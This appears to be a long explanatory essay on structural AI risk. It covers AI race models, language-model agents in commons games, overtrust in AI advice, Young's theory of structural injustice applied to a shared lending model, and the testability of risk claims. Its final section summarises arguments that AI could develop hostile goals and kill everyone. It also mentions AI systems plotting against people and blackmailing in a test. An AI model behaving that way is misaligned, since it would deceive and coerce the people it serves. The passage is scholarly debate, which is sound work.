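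Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability *μ*, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions gains a team 1 point, so skill mostly decides the race if *μ* is 10, but a careless team can beat a much more skilled one if *μ* is 0.5.

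Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with a probability of 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, with a probability of 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

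*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, or *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

This is an equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to this case and three variations of it.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
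|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams instead of five | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| *μ* = 3 instead of 2 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does more information. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. Teams that don't know anyone's capability can't tell when the race is this close.

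The table is also a small sensitivity analysis. The percentages differ a lot between columns, but in each column cutting the number of teams helps most, followed by halving the enmity and then raising *μ*. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement about which measure works best may matter more for a decision than accurate figures.

But the ranking doesn't always hold. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a *μ* of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five therefore lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. When *μ* and enmity are both low, making all capabilities public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

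### What later race models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn. Later models give less support to secrecy. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about rivals can reduce competition, if states discover that they are far apart, or increase it, if they discover that they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Before using the 2013 result as an argument against letting outside evaluators into AI companies, the analyst has to ask whether the companies could slow down in response to what the evaluators report.

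Other models give competitors a different trade-off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off.

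*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, the safety level is 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose that a disaster is worth 0 and the rival pauses. If *W* is 0.1, a country that pauses gets at least 0.9 even if it loses, while a country that races can expect at most 0.85. If *W* is 0.5 and the two are evenly matched, pausing is worth 0.75 on average, so racing is tempting if it makes victory nearly certain, because its expected value is then close to 0.85. The disagreement between pessimistic and optimistic models is therefore partly about how much the winner would gain.

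### Races in which players copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well instead of calculating the best one. Players race in pairs through rounds of development towards a large prize. Safe players give up some of their payoff to take precautions, and move at speed 1. Unsafe players move at a higher speed *v*, but may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this is *p* for a player who is always unsafe. A third type starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

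When the prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, two thresholds decide what happens. If both players are unsafe, they finish *v* times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with a probability of 1 − *p*. Both would do better by being safe if *v* × (1 − *p*) is below 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

For safe behaviour to spread, the risk has to be higher. Suppose half of a player's opponents are safe and half unsafe. A safe player shares the prize with safe opponents and loses to the others. An unsafe player wins the whole prize from safe opponents and shares it with the others, so it collects three times as much before counting speed and setbacks. Safe behaviour does better only if

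*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players become safe without regulation. Between the thresholds, players become unsafe even though they would all do better if everyone were safe, so regulation would help. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the players as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would reduce welfare.

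That warning depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues found similar results when the racers share the setback, but their calculation, like the formula for a multipolar trap, includes only the competitors' welfare. An analyst who also included everyone else's would want regulation at lower levels of risk.

The results also change if the prize is far away. Profits along the way then matter more, and so does the chance of discovery, because an unsafe player who is discovered earns nothing in that round. Safe strategies usually take over if either the risk of a setback or the chance of discovery is high enough.

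### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar game on 338 people. Playing online in pairs, they chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race ended at a random time after at least five rounds, and the leader won a prize. But the winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

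The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, people tended to match a rival's unsafe choices. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

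The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had acted safely, players who were behind were more likely to switch to acting unsafely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and no comparison group developed the technology alone. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas structural harms often fall on other people.

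Falling behind may affect states differently. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and not very capable avoids using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

### What agent-based models add

Many race models assume that competitors are alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players and lists this among its limitations. An agent-based model can instead give each actor its own circumstances and rules. A computer program simulates how the actors respond to one another and records the overall result.

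A small change in one actor's behaviour can greatly change the overall outcome. In a variant of the lending case, each of the ten lenders switches to the AI model only after a certain number of others have. One switches immediately, another after one lender has switched, another after two, and so on up to nine, so all ten eventually switch. If the lender that was waiting for one other waits for two instead, the first lender switches and nobody follows, even though the average number of others that lenders wait for has barely changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with an example about rioters.

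To calibrate such a model, an analyst uses records to set whatever is measurable, such as wages and prices. The analyst then runs the model many times with different values for everything else, keeps the values that reproduce what happened, and tests them on another region.

A model may fit the outcome well without showing what caused it. If all ten lenders switched, they may have followed one another, or each may have been ready to switch from the start. Persuading one early lender to wait might have stopped nearly all the others in the first case, but would have made almost no difference in the second. The dates of the switches would help distinguish the two cases, since lenders that were all ready from the start would probably have switched at about the same time.

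### Language models as simulated actors

Some researchers now use language models as the actors instead of writing rules for how the actors behave. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, in which copies of a model share a resource such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents decide how much to catch and can then discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. A group survives if the fish last for 12 months. Even the best model had a survival rate below 54%, and most models exhausted the resource. Groups did better when the agents could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

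These figures describe the models of 2024, but newer models are not necessarily more cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often cooperated less than some ordinary language models in a game about contributing to a shared fund. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had used with people. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, and their behaviour varied less.

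That comparison is a good reason not to treat language models as substitutes for people. A simulation with ten copies of one model may show them all racing or all holding back simply because the copies respond alike. Language models are also doubtful substitutes for firms. A firm's decision results from budgets, contracts and arguments between departments, and a prompt to act as a chief executive includes few of these.

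The simulations are most informative when the question is about AI agents themselves. If companies let language models set prices, an experiment with those models directly tests part of the real system. But the results apply only to similar models, instructions and markets, as Keppo and colleagues' results for mixed pairs of sellers showed.

### Stocks, flows and loops

System dynamics is useful for harms that build up gradually. The analyst describes the situation with stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which raise or lower them. The water in a bath is a stock, and the tap and the drain control its flows.

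*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a loop that fits this method. Organisations increasingly ask language models for help with decisions about an uncertain future. Errors in such advice are hard to detect, so people trust it too much and see less reason to check it. They then use it more, and other organisations take this as a sign that it works.

Suppose a planning ministry has 100 people who can check an AI model's advice. Each year a tenth of them leave, and the ministry hires one new checker for every ten errors they find. At first each checker finds one error a year, so ten people leave and ten join. Then the ministry buys a new version of the model, which makes as many errors but writes more convincingly, so each checker finds only one error every two years. The ministry now hires five people to replace the ten who leave. The remaining 95 find fewer errors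 in total, and the number of checkers keeps falling.

| Response | Checkers at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| Hire 20 extra checkers once | 120 | 72 | 43 |
| Base hiring on an outside audit of all errors | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the ministry did nothing, its staff would find only about 30 errors a year after ten years, down from 100 at the start. This would look like progress, even though the advice would be as bad as before. Hiring extra checkers delays the decline by less than four years. The audit stops it, because hiring no longer depends on how many errors the staff find.

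The figures are invented, and the result depends on which loops the analyst includes. For example, a public scandal over one bad decision might lead the ministry to hire many more checkers. An analyst who left out such reactions would predict a decline that real institutions might reverse.

### Scenarios, pathways and expert judgement

Often nobody knows enough about a structural risk to write equations for it. Kilian proposes studying structural risks through scenario mapping, simulation and exploratory foresight. In scenario mapping, the analyst chooses a few uncertain conditions, works out what would happen under each combination, and looks for measures that help in most of them. In the lending case, the analyst may not know whether rival vendors will appear. Requiring each lender to keep two reviewers works either way, but requiring lenders to use different models works only if rival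 vendors appear.

Pathway modelling follows one route to harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) names a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six catastrophic risks, then draws a flowchart of the causes between them. Each arrow in the flowchart is a place to intervene. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model that can help make weapons, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For the lending case, the hazard might be dependence on one model, the event might be the closure of the last training course for reviewers, and the consequence might be that the roofer can't get a second opinion.

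A flowchart that runs only from hazard to harm leaves out feedback. Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it, have the same limitation. Jackson and colleagues note that standard versions can't contain loops, so they are a poor choice for Pilditch's problem unless the analyst extends them, for example by giving each year its own copy of every variable.

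The probabilities often have to come from experts. People who understand both AI and the field at risk are scarce, and some workshop participants were interested in using language models as simulated experts. Their estimates can be close to those of human experts, but this does not show that the estimates are accurate. Using language models to estimate the dangers of language models is also circular.

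The workshop focused on misuse in cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues left out job losses and algorithmic bias, although they think some of the same questions about method may apply there. Participants warned that a model covering only a few scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. Such a bound is enough to compare interventions but not to declare a system safe.

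### Which claims have met data

| Method | Data needed | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Actors, options, and ranges for gains and losses | Equilibria and the thresholds between them | The assumed payoffs or identical players determine the answer |
| System dynamics | Stocks, flows and delays over time | Trends, and loops worth breaking | An important loop is missing or has the wrong strength |
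| Agent-based models | Differences between actors, their rules and links | A range of overall results | Several sets of rules fit the same history |
| Language-model agents | Models, prompts and a simulated setting | Behaviour of those agents | The analyst treats the agents as people or firms |
| Scenario and pathway mapping | Case histories and knowledge of causes | Possible routes and places to intervene | A vivid story seems likelier than it is |
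| Expert judgement | Qualified experts and a careful procedure | Rough probabilities | Experts share the same blind spots |

Very few structural claims about AI have been through the last of the six steps. The claim that pricing software can keep prices high without an agreement has the best support, from simulated markets and German petrol stations. The claim that competitors match each other's unsafe choices has some support from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, although they found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but have mostly used simulations to study how this affects job applicants. Nobody has tested how the number of AI developers affects the chance of a disaster, or measured the strength of Pilditch's loop in a real organisation.

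An insurer can test a flood model against past floods, but the AI disasters that these models describe have not happened, so the models can't be tested in the same way. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend testing parts of a model. For Pilditch's loop, a researcher could show audit results to half of an organisation's teams, chosen at random, and see whether those teams check the AI model's advice more often than the rest. If they don't, the audit in the ministry example would not work as the table assumes, even if the rest of the loop is real.

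Jackson and colleagues also advise listing a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revising the model when an assumption fails instead of waiting for a fixed date. A supervisor's model of the lending case might assume that reviewers can return to work within a month. If the region's last training course closed, the supervisor would need to change that figure at once, because any plan to suspend the AI model would depend on it.

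## Assigning responsibility when no one is at fault

An analyst may explain how a structural harm arises and still not know who should address it. People usually answer that question by finding whoever did wrong. In the lending case, they would find a vendor whose model works as described and ten lenders that acted lawfully. If the analyst concludes that nobody is responsible, the roofer's exclusion looks like bad luck, and nobody has a reason to end it.

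### Hidden fault, unpredictable machines and ordinary conduct

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who should answer for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programming errors, missing safety hardware and weak testing all contributed, so no single mistake explained the overdoses.

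Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). If a machine keeps learning after its maker sells it, neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control what it does, so blaming either seems unfair.

The analyst can separate these problems by asking what would solve each one. Suppose the lenders' model treats the roofer's winter months as unemployment because one engineer mislabelled the data, a tester missed the error and a manager hurried the release. This is a problem of many hands, and a complete record of who did what would let a court divide the blame. If the model instead learned the rule by itself and nobody could have foreseen it, there is a responsibility gap, which better methods of predicting and controlling models would narrow. But even with a complete record and a perfectly predictable model, the roofer could still find nobody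 at fault, because everyone did what the law and custom allow.

### Sandy's search for a home

The political theorist Iris Marion Young wrote the most influential account of cases where no one is at fault. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat nearer her job. An agent goes out of his way to help, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can take a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes away. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, as landlords there usually require. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

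In Young's view, this is an injustice even though the landlord, the agent and the developer all followed accepted rules. Nor is it bad luck, because a shortage of cheap housing is predictable in a city that leaves housing mostly to the market. Young later developed the story in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death. According to Risse's (2011) review, Sandy also faces some discrimination as a single mother in this version. Young's argument doesn't depend on that, since even without discrimination, Sandy would not have found a flat she could afford.

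Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under the liability model, which comes from law, a person is responsible for a harm if their action caused it, and usually only if the action was voluntary and informed. Under the social connection model, people are responsible for working to change an unjust process if their actions contribute to it.

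| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Those who caused the harm, which usually clears everyone else | Everyone who takes part in the process, including people it harms |
| What is wrong | Someone departed from normal conduct | Normal conduct may itself produce injustice |
| Main concern | Punishment or compensation for the past | Less injustice in the future |
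| How people share it | Each answers for a separate act | Each is partly responsible for the whole, because nobody can separate the contributions |
| How people discharge it | Alone, for example by paying | By joining others to change the process |

Young's main example in 2005 is the clothing trade. A factory owner who has workers beaten is guilty of a crime, and she wants courts to punish him. But many owners compete at the edge of bankruptcy, and when one sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. Punishing owners one at a time therefore changes little for the workers.

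She also had a practical reason for separating responsibility from blame. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves or accuse others, and an organiser needs them to cooperate. The evidence on this is mixed. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli reply in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that the movement against sweatshops succeeded partly because blaming companies such as Nike gave shoppers a clear reason to act. *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* (Smyth, 2021) also argues that the social connection model is less realistic and less effective than it appears.

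### What each party can do for the refused borrower

Before asking anyone to help the roofer, the analyst has to check whether his exclusion is a structural injustice in Young's sense. She defines this as a process that puts large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while benefiting others. One refused roofer doesn't meet that definition, but it fits if the model turns away most people with seasonal incomes and they need credit to run their businesses.

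The analyst then lists who takes part in the process. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, reads Young as using participation to decide who is responsible, and four parameters to decide roughly what each participant should do:

1. **Power** is the ability to change the process. The vendor can change the model but not the lenders' staffing. One lender can give the roofer a second look but can't keep the region's training course open.
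2. **Privilege** is what a participant gains from the process, and so how easily it could bear a change. The vendor gains from every sale. The lenders save on reviewers but end up worse off once all have switched. Borrowers whom the model approves may gain too, through cheaper loans.
3. **Interest** is what a participant stands to gain from change. Refused borrowers have the most to gain, but the lenders would also be better off if they all kept their reviewers.
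4. **Collective ability** is how readily a participant can act with others. A trade association of lenders could organise a joint scheme within weeks. Refused borrowers are scattered and may not know that others are in the same position.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | High over the model | High | Low | High, through its contracts with all ten lenders |
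| Lenders | Low alone, high together | Some savings, outweighed by losses | Moderate | High |
| Regulator | High | None | Depends on its legal duties | High, because it can summon the others |
| Borrowers' groups | Low | None | High | Low at first |

These ratings lead to different requests. The analyst can ask the vendor to train a separate version for each lender and to tell refused applicants which facts counted against them. The lenders can refer doubtful refusals to a person, and can jointly pay for reviewers that none of them would employ on its own. The regulator can publish the number of applicants refused by all ten lenders, supervise the joint scheme so that it doesn't become a cartel, and impose a charge if the lenders fail to agree on the scheme. The regulator would probably need to use its own powers, because the EU AI Act's duties mainly concern one system at a time.

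Borrowers' groups can collect members' loan refusals and look for a pattern. Young expects victims to share responsibility because they often understand the process best. Owen (2021), in *Solidarity and The Politics of Redress*, points out a paradox in this, since people who suffer an injustice would need the decision-making power that it denies them. The order of the requests therefore matters, because a roofers' association can't argue about the overlap between ten models until the regulator has published the figures.

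### When one algorithm refuses someone everywhere

Most research on fair algorithms compares groups within one system, for example by checking error rates for men and women at one lender. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew on Young to argue that this is too narrow. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) quotes her conclusion that algorithmic fairness "does not accommodate structural injustices in its current scope", but defines structural injustice differently, as a departure from a fair pattern of outcomes, such as equality, that fairness metrics are supposed to detect. This definition makes structural injustice measurable, but it limits the analyst to the data of one decision-making system, which is too narrow for the roofer's case.

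In *AI and Structural Injustice* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim recommend structural injustice as a foundation for governing AI because it combines an explanation of how an outcome arises with a judgment about whether it is just. They contrast this approach with lists of values and tallies of harms and benefits. They also follow Young in holding that organisations have some responsibility for addressing structural injustice in the future, even if they did not cause it.

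Refusing someone everywhere can be wrong even if they don't belong to a disadvantaged group. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem by itself. A lender that refused people for a silly reason would mostly hurt its own business, and the people it refused could go elsewhere. It becomes a moral problem when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same silly reason then shuts someone out of a whole field of opportunity. One remedy they consider is adding some randomness to the decisions, so that an error doesn't exclude the same person every time. If the roofer fell just below the cut-off at ten lenders, and each independently approved a random one in ten of such applicants, he would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one loan.

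Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this kind of exclusion, which they call outcome homogenisation. They divide the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share that would fail with every one if the decisions were independent. In the earlier example, if ten lenders each refused 60% of applicants independently, about 0.6% of applicants would be refused by all ten. If the lenders shared one model, they would all refuse the same 60%, a ratio of about 100. If they used different models and 6% of applicants were still refused by all ten, the ratio would be about 10.

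In tests on fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an auditor who compared only the refusal rates of different groups could miss much of it. Results for foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation. These benchmark tests don't show how often real lenders or employers exclude the same people.

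*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. The lending case shows when that doubt would be reasonable. If all ten of the old reviewers had followed the same rule of thumb about seasonal income, the roofer would have had no better chance with them than with one model. But perhaps four of the ten would have lent to him, so the shared model did make his exclusion more likely.

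The 2026 paper also finds that people's control over their own prospects is a reason both for and against lenders sharing a model. If the ten lenders use different models, the roofer can try the next lender after a rejection, but if they share one, he has only one set of rules to learn, and all ten will accept him if he can meet them. All ten will also accept an applicant who discovers how to cheat the shared model.

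### Whether liability can reach further

Barry and Ferracioli think Young dismissed liability too quickly. In her view, a person is liable only if the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without their action. Courts often apply a weaker test. If two people light fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable, even if either fire alone would have destroyed it. The region's training course for reviewers might close in a similar way. If it needs three lenders and all ten have withdrawn, no single lender could save it by returning, yet all ten contributed to its closure.

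They also separate the grounds of liability, such as fault, from what a person is liable to, such as blame or cost. A lender might owe money towards a new course without deserving blame. This moves their account closer to Young's view while keeping the link to past conduct. It still gives the roofer no legal claim, because no lender owed him a loan or a second opinion.

Barry and Ferracioli also object that Young overlooks people with real power. They trace Sandy's situation largely to politicians who made bad choices about housing. An analyst of the lending case should likewise check what the regulator knew when it let all ten lenders depend on one model.

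### Does looking forward excuse the past?

Martha Nussbaum raised the best-known objection in her foreword to Young's book. If responsibility concerns only the future, someone who ignores it this year can only be asked to act next year, and never has to answer for the delay. Nussbaum thought such people deserve blame for failing to act.

Barry and Ferracioli similarly object that a country that wastes its money on weapons could claim to have less capacity to help workers than a prudent country, and so do less. They add that everyone would have a reason to wait, since they would lose nothing by waiting. A lender that paid out its savings as dividends could tell the other nine that it can't afford to contribute to the shared reviewers.

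On Risse's account, Young allows others to criticise people who do too little, but that is a mild answer to years of neglect. It would be better to treat the failure to act as a new wrong that warrants ordinary blame. Barry and Ferracioli warn that this would bring Young's view much closer to the liability model. An analyst can accept this, and it is a reason to record when each party learned of the harm and what it could have done then. If the regulator published the figures in year three and the vendor still sold everyone the same version in year six, the vendor could no longer say that nobody had noticed.

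McKeown (2024), in *With Power Comes Responsibility*, makes such changes part of the theory by dividing structural injustice into three types:

- **Pure** injustice is the unintended result of many separate activities. The lenders' first purchases fit this description.
- **Avoidable** injustice continues although powerful agents could reduce it. The lending case would become avoidable once the regulator had the figures and the authority to act.
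- **Deliberate** injustice continues because powerful agents keep it going for their own benefit. The vendor would be an example if it offered discounts to lenders that dismissed their reviewers, so that they could never leave.

According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Young treated homelessness as simply structural, but McKeown classes it as avoidable and holds that powerful agents bear moral responsibility for avoidable and deliberate injustices. The paper applies this to the tests developers use to compare AI models and concludes that the injustices it finds there are also avoidable.

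Intention distinguishes deliberate from avoidable structural injustice, but Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown doesn't analyse intention enough. A vendor may know that its contracts keep people like the roofer out, and profit from those contracts, without wanting that result. An analyst who can't establish what the vendor intended can still report what it knew, what it earned and what alternatives it had, which are easier to document.

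### When everyone is responsible

The other common objection to Young is that a responsibility everyone shares belongs to no one. She replies that each participant is personally responsible for part of the outcome. This differs from collective responsibility, where a company can be responsible for something as a body even though none of its employees is.

This answers the charge in theory, but the multipolar trap remains. A lender that accepts its share of responsibility and keeps its reviewers still loses the 2 units it would have gained by switching. Young also leaves people much discretion over how and when to act, so it is hard to tell whether someone is reluctant or has chosen a different method. Mara Marin's *Structural Responsibility* suggests asking what each person could do from their position to disrupt the way the structure maintains itself. A loan officer, for instance, could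 record every refusal that looked wrong and send the list to the regulator. The analyst can make shared responsibility more definite by proposing for each participant a task, a deadline and a person to check the work.

Gunnemyr objects that participation is the wrong test of responsibility. Someone who has no part in child prostitution but could greatly reduce it surely has some responsibility to do so. Similarly, a wealthy foundation outside the region could probably pay for a reviewers' course, so it seems to belong on the list even though it has never lent anyone money. He also thinks that some participants have an excuse, or other obligations that outweigh this one. The analyst can therefore start the list with participants, but should add outsiders who could easily help.

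### Paying for harm without finding fault

Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm even if they neither intended it nor were careless. Young includes it in the liability model because it still holds a particular party responsible for a particular past event. It therefore fits Sandy's case poorly, but it is a reasonable fit for the day when the shared model fails and all ten lenders stop lending.

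Suppose such a failure costs each lender's borrowers 60 units and the vendor must pay, even if no court finds that anyone was careless. With a 5% chance of failure each year, the expected bill is 3 units per lender. If the vendor adds this to its price, the increase cancels the 3 units that a lender gains from the model. Switching also costs the lender 1 unit in lost reviewers, so the lender keeps its reviewers. At 20 units per failure, the price would rise by only 1 unit and the lender would still gain 1 unit by switching. The lender would break even at 40 units per failure.

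A vendor facing ten claims at once might go bankrupt, so a regulator could require it to buy insurance. If the ten lenders had separate models, an insurer with enough money for two claims could pay in full in almost 99 years out of 100. With one shared model, the insurer would need enough for all ten claims, or 600 units, and would charge for holding the larger reserve. A different model could then be cheaper to insure, which would give lenders a reason to choose one.

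Neither arrangement helps the roofer in the usual case, when the model works and he is refused a loan. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product, but it provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, which excludes a refused loan.

A public fund can compensate people without establishing who caused the harm. Since 1974, New Zealand has covered accidental injuries regardless of who caused them, and in return injured people mostly can't sue for compensation. Young criticised this kind of approach in the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who works out what society owes people by asking what insurance they would have bought. She objected that it compensates people afterwards instead of changing the structures that harm them. Risse thinks this is unfair because Dworkin's theory also justifies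 continuing measures to make society more equal.

A fund for refused borrowers could pay the roofer for his lost business or pay reviewers to look at his application again. A levy of 1 unit a year on each lender that used the shared model would raise 10 units a year for the fund if all ten lenders still switched to the model. A levy of more than 2 units would raise nothing because no lender would switch, but the roofer could then take his application to the lenders' own reviewers.

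## Checking that a structural-risk claim can be wrong

A levy on ten lenders takes money from companies that broke no rule, so they can fairly ask what evidence would show that the analyst is mistaken. Critics of structural claims doubt that such evidence exists. They complain that "structural" is too vague and applies to everything, that no observation could count against a structural claim, and that such claims often present a convenient outcome as an explanation. Each complaint is right about some claims, and answering them can help identify what an analyst should write down before asking anyone to act.

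### How much cause is "mostly"

Two analysts can agree on every fact about the Uber crash and still disagree about whether it was mostly structural. That is partly why Clarke came to doubt that anyone needs the category.

More data would not always settle whether a harm is mostly due to one cause or another. Suppose a fleet of test cars has ten serious crashes per million miles. It would have four without pressure to impress investors, and three with fully attentive operators. Removing the pressure would prevent 60% of the crashes, and removing the inattention would prevent 70%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some crashes need both causes, so it is correct to say that the crashes are mostly due to the pressure and also that they are mostly due to inattention.

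The best reply is to drop "mostly" and give the estimates. An engineer can dispute the claim that there would be 60% fewer crashes without the pressure. An analyst who needs a category can still define one. A footnote in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* allows "structural risk" to mean risks where structural causes are especially important, as long as the writer says so and accepts a vague boundary. The one-agent test also has a vague boundary, because it asks whether a risk would "largely" remain. The analyst could decide beforehand that a risk is structural if no single actor could reduce it by more than a fifth. A critic who preferred a tenth would relabel some borderline cases without changing the estimates.

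In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the debate about existential risk from AI also use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" almost interchangeably. The researchers propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. This definition is clearer, but it gives less weight to gradual disempowerment, where people survive without influence.

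### Whether the label excludes anything

Every AI system comes from people with budgets, managers and usually competitors, so an analyst can find a structural cause behind almost any harm. Kilian, for example, holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. If the label "structural" fits every case, a regulator learns nothing about a particular case from it.

Treating structure as a perspective, as Clarke and Whittlestone do, partly answers this. A doctor can use a thermometer on every patient, and it is useful because the readings differ. Likewise, the structural perspective is useful only if analysts sometimes find that structure contributed very little. Suppose an employee at one lender types the wrong income limit into the model's settings, and the lender refuses 200 people before someone corrects it. If the other nine lenders work under the same deadlines and have gone ten years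 without such an error, the deadlines probably explain little of the mistake. An analyst who never reaches a finding like this has reason to doubt the method.

An analyst who gives this reply, defending structure as a perspective, can't also claim that structural risk is the largest class of AI risk or that it deserves a third of a research budget. Critics are right to object when a writer makes the modest claim under questioning and the ambitious one in a funding proposal.

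### Claims nobody could test and claims nobody has tested

Claims about slow harms with many causes can seem to fit any evidence. Suppose someone claims that shared AI models are making a region's economy fragile. If the region's lenders fail, the claim looks correct. If they don't, the claimant can say the region hasn't reached its tipping point. If they fail and then recover, the claimant can say the damage is building up out of sight.

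Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will have alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues, who founded a company that aims to automate work, ask for predictions about earlier systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

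But Barnett and colleagues also argue that, if the theory were true, people should expect AI systems to plot against them, yet people rarely catch one doing so. They add that the bad behaviour the book cites, such as blackmail in a test, looks human rather than alien. If they are right, the theory is testable, and evidence from present systems counts against it. A claim can't be both untestable and shown to be false, so a critic should decide which objection to make.

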